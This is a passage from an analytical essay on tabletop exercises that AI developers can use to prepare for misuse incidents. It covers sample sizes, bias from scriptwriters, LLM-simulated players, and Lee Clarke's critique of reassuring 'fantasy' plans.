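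Running a game with more groups makes its results less likely to be due to chance. If all four groups in a set of games have trouble with attribution, the true share of similar groups that would have trouble could still plausibly be as low as 47%. With ten groups, the number that played RAND's virus scenario, the lowest plausible figure rises to 74% if all ten have trouble. But every group plays the same script, so the organisers learn very little about how groups would respond to other crises.

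The scriptwriters' opinions can also shape what an exercise finds. A writer who thinks that open-weight models make controls pointless can introduce such a model in the second turn, and the players will then conclude that their controls are pointless. RAND says that its games identify issues and don't forecast events. That is a fair description of a few short games, and it means nobody should cite them as evidence of how likely a crisis is. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the script can also create the issues that a game identifies. Changing one assumption and playing again would answer it better. In the FlowGPT exercise, for instance, the organisers could make the rival model noticeably weaker and see whether the cabinet still regrets withdrawing FlowGPT.

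Commercial pressure is the hardest thing to reproduce in an exercise, but developers could estimate its effect by timing small real incidents as they time exercises. If a commander takes 17 minutes to restrict the model in an exercise and 50 minutes in real cases of similar difficulty, much of the difference may come from pressure that the exercise lacked. The company would need several such cases, because one slow response could have many causes, and it would have to be willing to admit that commercial concerns had delayed the commander.

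Finally, a script can go out of date within months. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and by June it had released a model of the same class to the public. A scenario written in April about a few trusted users would have needed rewriting by summer. Findings about people seem to last longer. GAO found the same kinds of coordination and information problems throughout a decade of reports, and a missing phone number is a problem whichever model the criminals are using. Planners should therefore assume that anything they learn about what a model can do, or how fast an attack moves, will soon be out of date, and check the other findings whenever the company reorganises.

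### Simulated players

Language models could make up for the shortage of exercise runs. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a system called Snow Globe in which models can act as the players, the moderator or both. They tried it on an existing tabletop exercise about AI incidents, in which players draw a random incident and then a series of random injects (new developments to respond to). A single simulated player, standing in for the whole group, finished in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. At that speed, a developer could run the exercise more than 1,400 times in a day.

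Hogan and Brennen also simulated a dispute between two invented countries, running it 20 times for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two peaceful leaders, four runs with one peaceful and one aggressive leader, and 14 runs with two aggressive leaders. They see this as a sign that a player's personality affects the outcome, and contrast it with an earlier study that used multiple-choice decisions and found language models poor at taking players' backgrounds into account. They warn against trusting the exact probabilities.

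That warning should go further. The instructions told the aggressive leaders to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war, so the model was partly following them. The difference between one conflict and four in 20 runs could easily be chance. A developer could remove the effect of chance by running the game 2,000 times, but that would precisely measure how one model plays the game, not how people would.

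Simulated players are still useful before an exercise. Planners could give Ostrand's hospital scenario to several hundred simulated teams and read only the unusual runs. If some teams shut down the model at 09:05, the planners need an inject for that. If half of them misunderstand the agency's demand, the wording is probably unclear. The planners should use models from different companies, since runs of a single model may all share the same blind spot.

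AI models could be even more useful as opponents, like the AI agent that played China in the CSIS game. Today's models are far more capable than the small one Hogan and Brennen recommended in 2024, which could run on a gaming laptop. A simulated attacker is useful if it finds a weakness that the defenders can confirm, even if it doesn't behave like a typical human.

To find out how well simulated teams stand in for real ones, a developer could give both the same scenario, without showing the models what the people did, and compare their decisions. Even if the decisions matched closely, the simulation would miss most of what a live exercise tests. It assumes that an engineer has permission to change the filter, unless somebody writes otherwise, and that the commander can always be reached by phone. It also doesn't help the real staff get to know one another. In Manchester, doctors and nurses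 could recognise colleagues from Exercise Socrates and know that they had done this before.

### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke makes a more basic criticism in *Mission Improbable* (1999), arguing that some emergency plans are "fantasy documents" that mainly persuade people that an organisation has a danger under control. His examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and surviving a nuclear war.

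Clarke criticises plans made with little or no experience of the emergency, rather than all planning. An organisation that deals with an emergency often can base its plan on experience. One without that experience may still need a plan to get a licence or calm the public, so its planners borrow from events that look similar. Planners for a nuclear accident might point to successful evacuations before storms, for example, although people may behave very differently when they fear radiation. The finished plan looks technical and complete. Clarke doesn't claim that the planners are lying, and officials may come to believe the plan themselves.

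AI developers fit this description closely. They have very little experience of misuse emergencies, Californian law requires them to publish safety frameworks, and they borrow most of the methods described here from fire services and hospitals. An exercise can add to the fantasy, because a plan sounds more reassuring when the developer can say it has been tested.

Cygnus shows how this can happen without anyone hiding the truth. The report said plainly that the country wasn't ready. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had learned about the exercise and the board set up to deal with its findings. "I found that reassuring," he said, because the board had resources to fix the problems. But it stopped meeting for a year while he was in office.

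The best answer to Clarke is that an exercise can give an organisation some of the experience its plan lacks, provided that the exercise allows the plan to fail. When Ostrand's engineers took 31 minutes to get a second approval, the company learned of a delay that drafting the plan would not have revealed. The Manchester plan was also new and untested when staff used it in Exercise Socrates, and two months later it worked well enough for hospitals to rely on it. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* adds that somebody has to carry out the recommendations, a condition that Cygnus did not meet.

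Exercises are a less reliable guide to the response in the most extreme emergencies, because nobody can stage one. Success in an exercise with 40 test accounts is weak evidence that a developer could handle an attack on a national power grid. A developer can be honest about this limit by stating the largest attack it has practised for and marking the rest of the plan as untested.

Ostrand can also set itself a penalty for failing an exercise. Its executives could agree beforehand not to release their next model until two engineers have applied a test filter within ten minutes on a weekend. The head of sales would then have a reason to care about the duty rota. If the executives refuse, the board should ask them what penalty they would accept if the plan failed.
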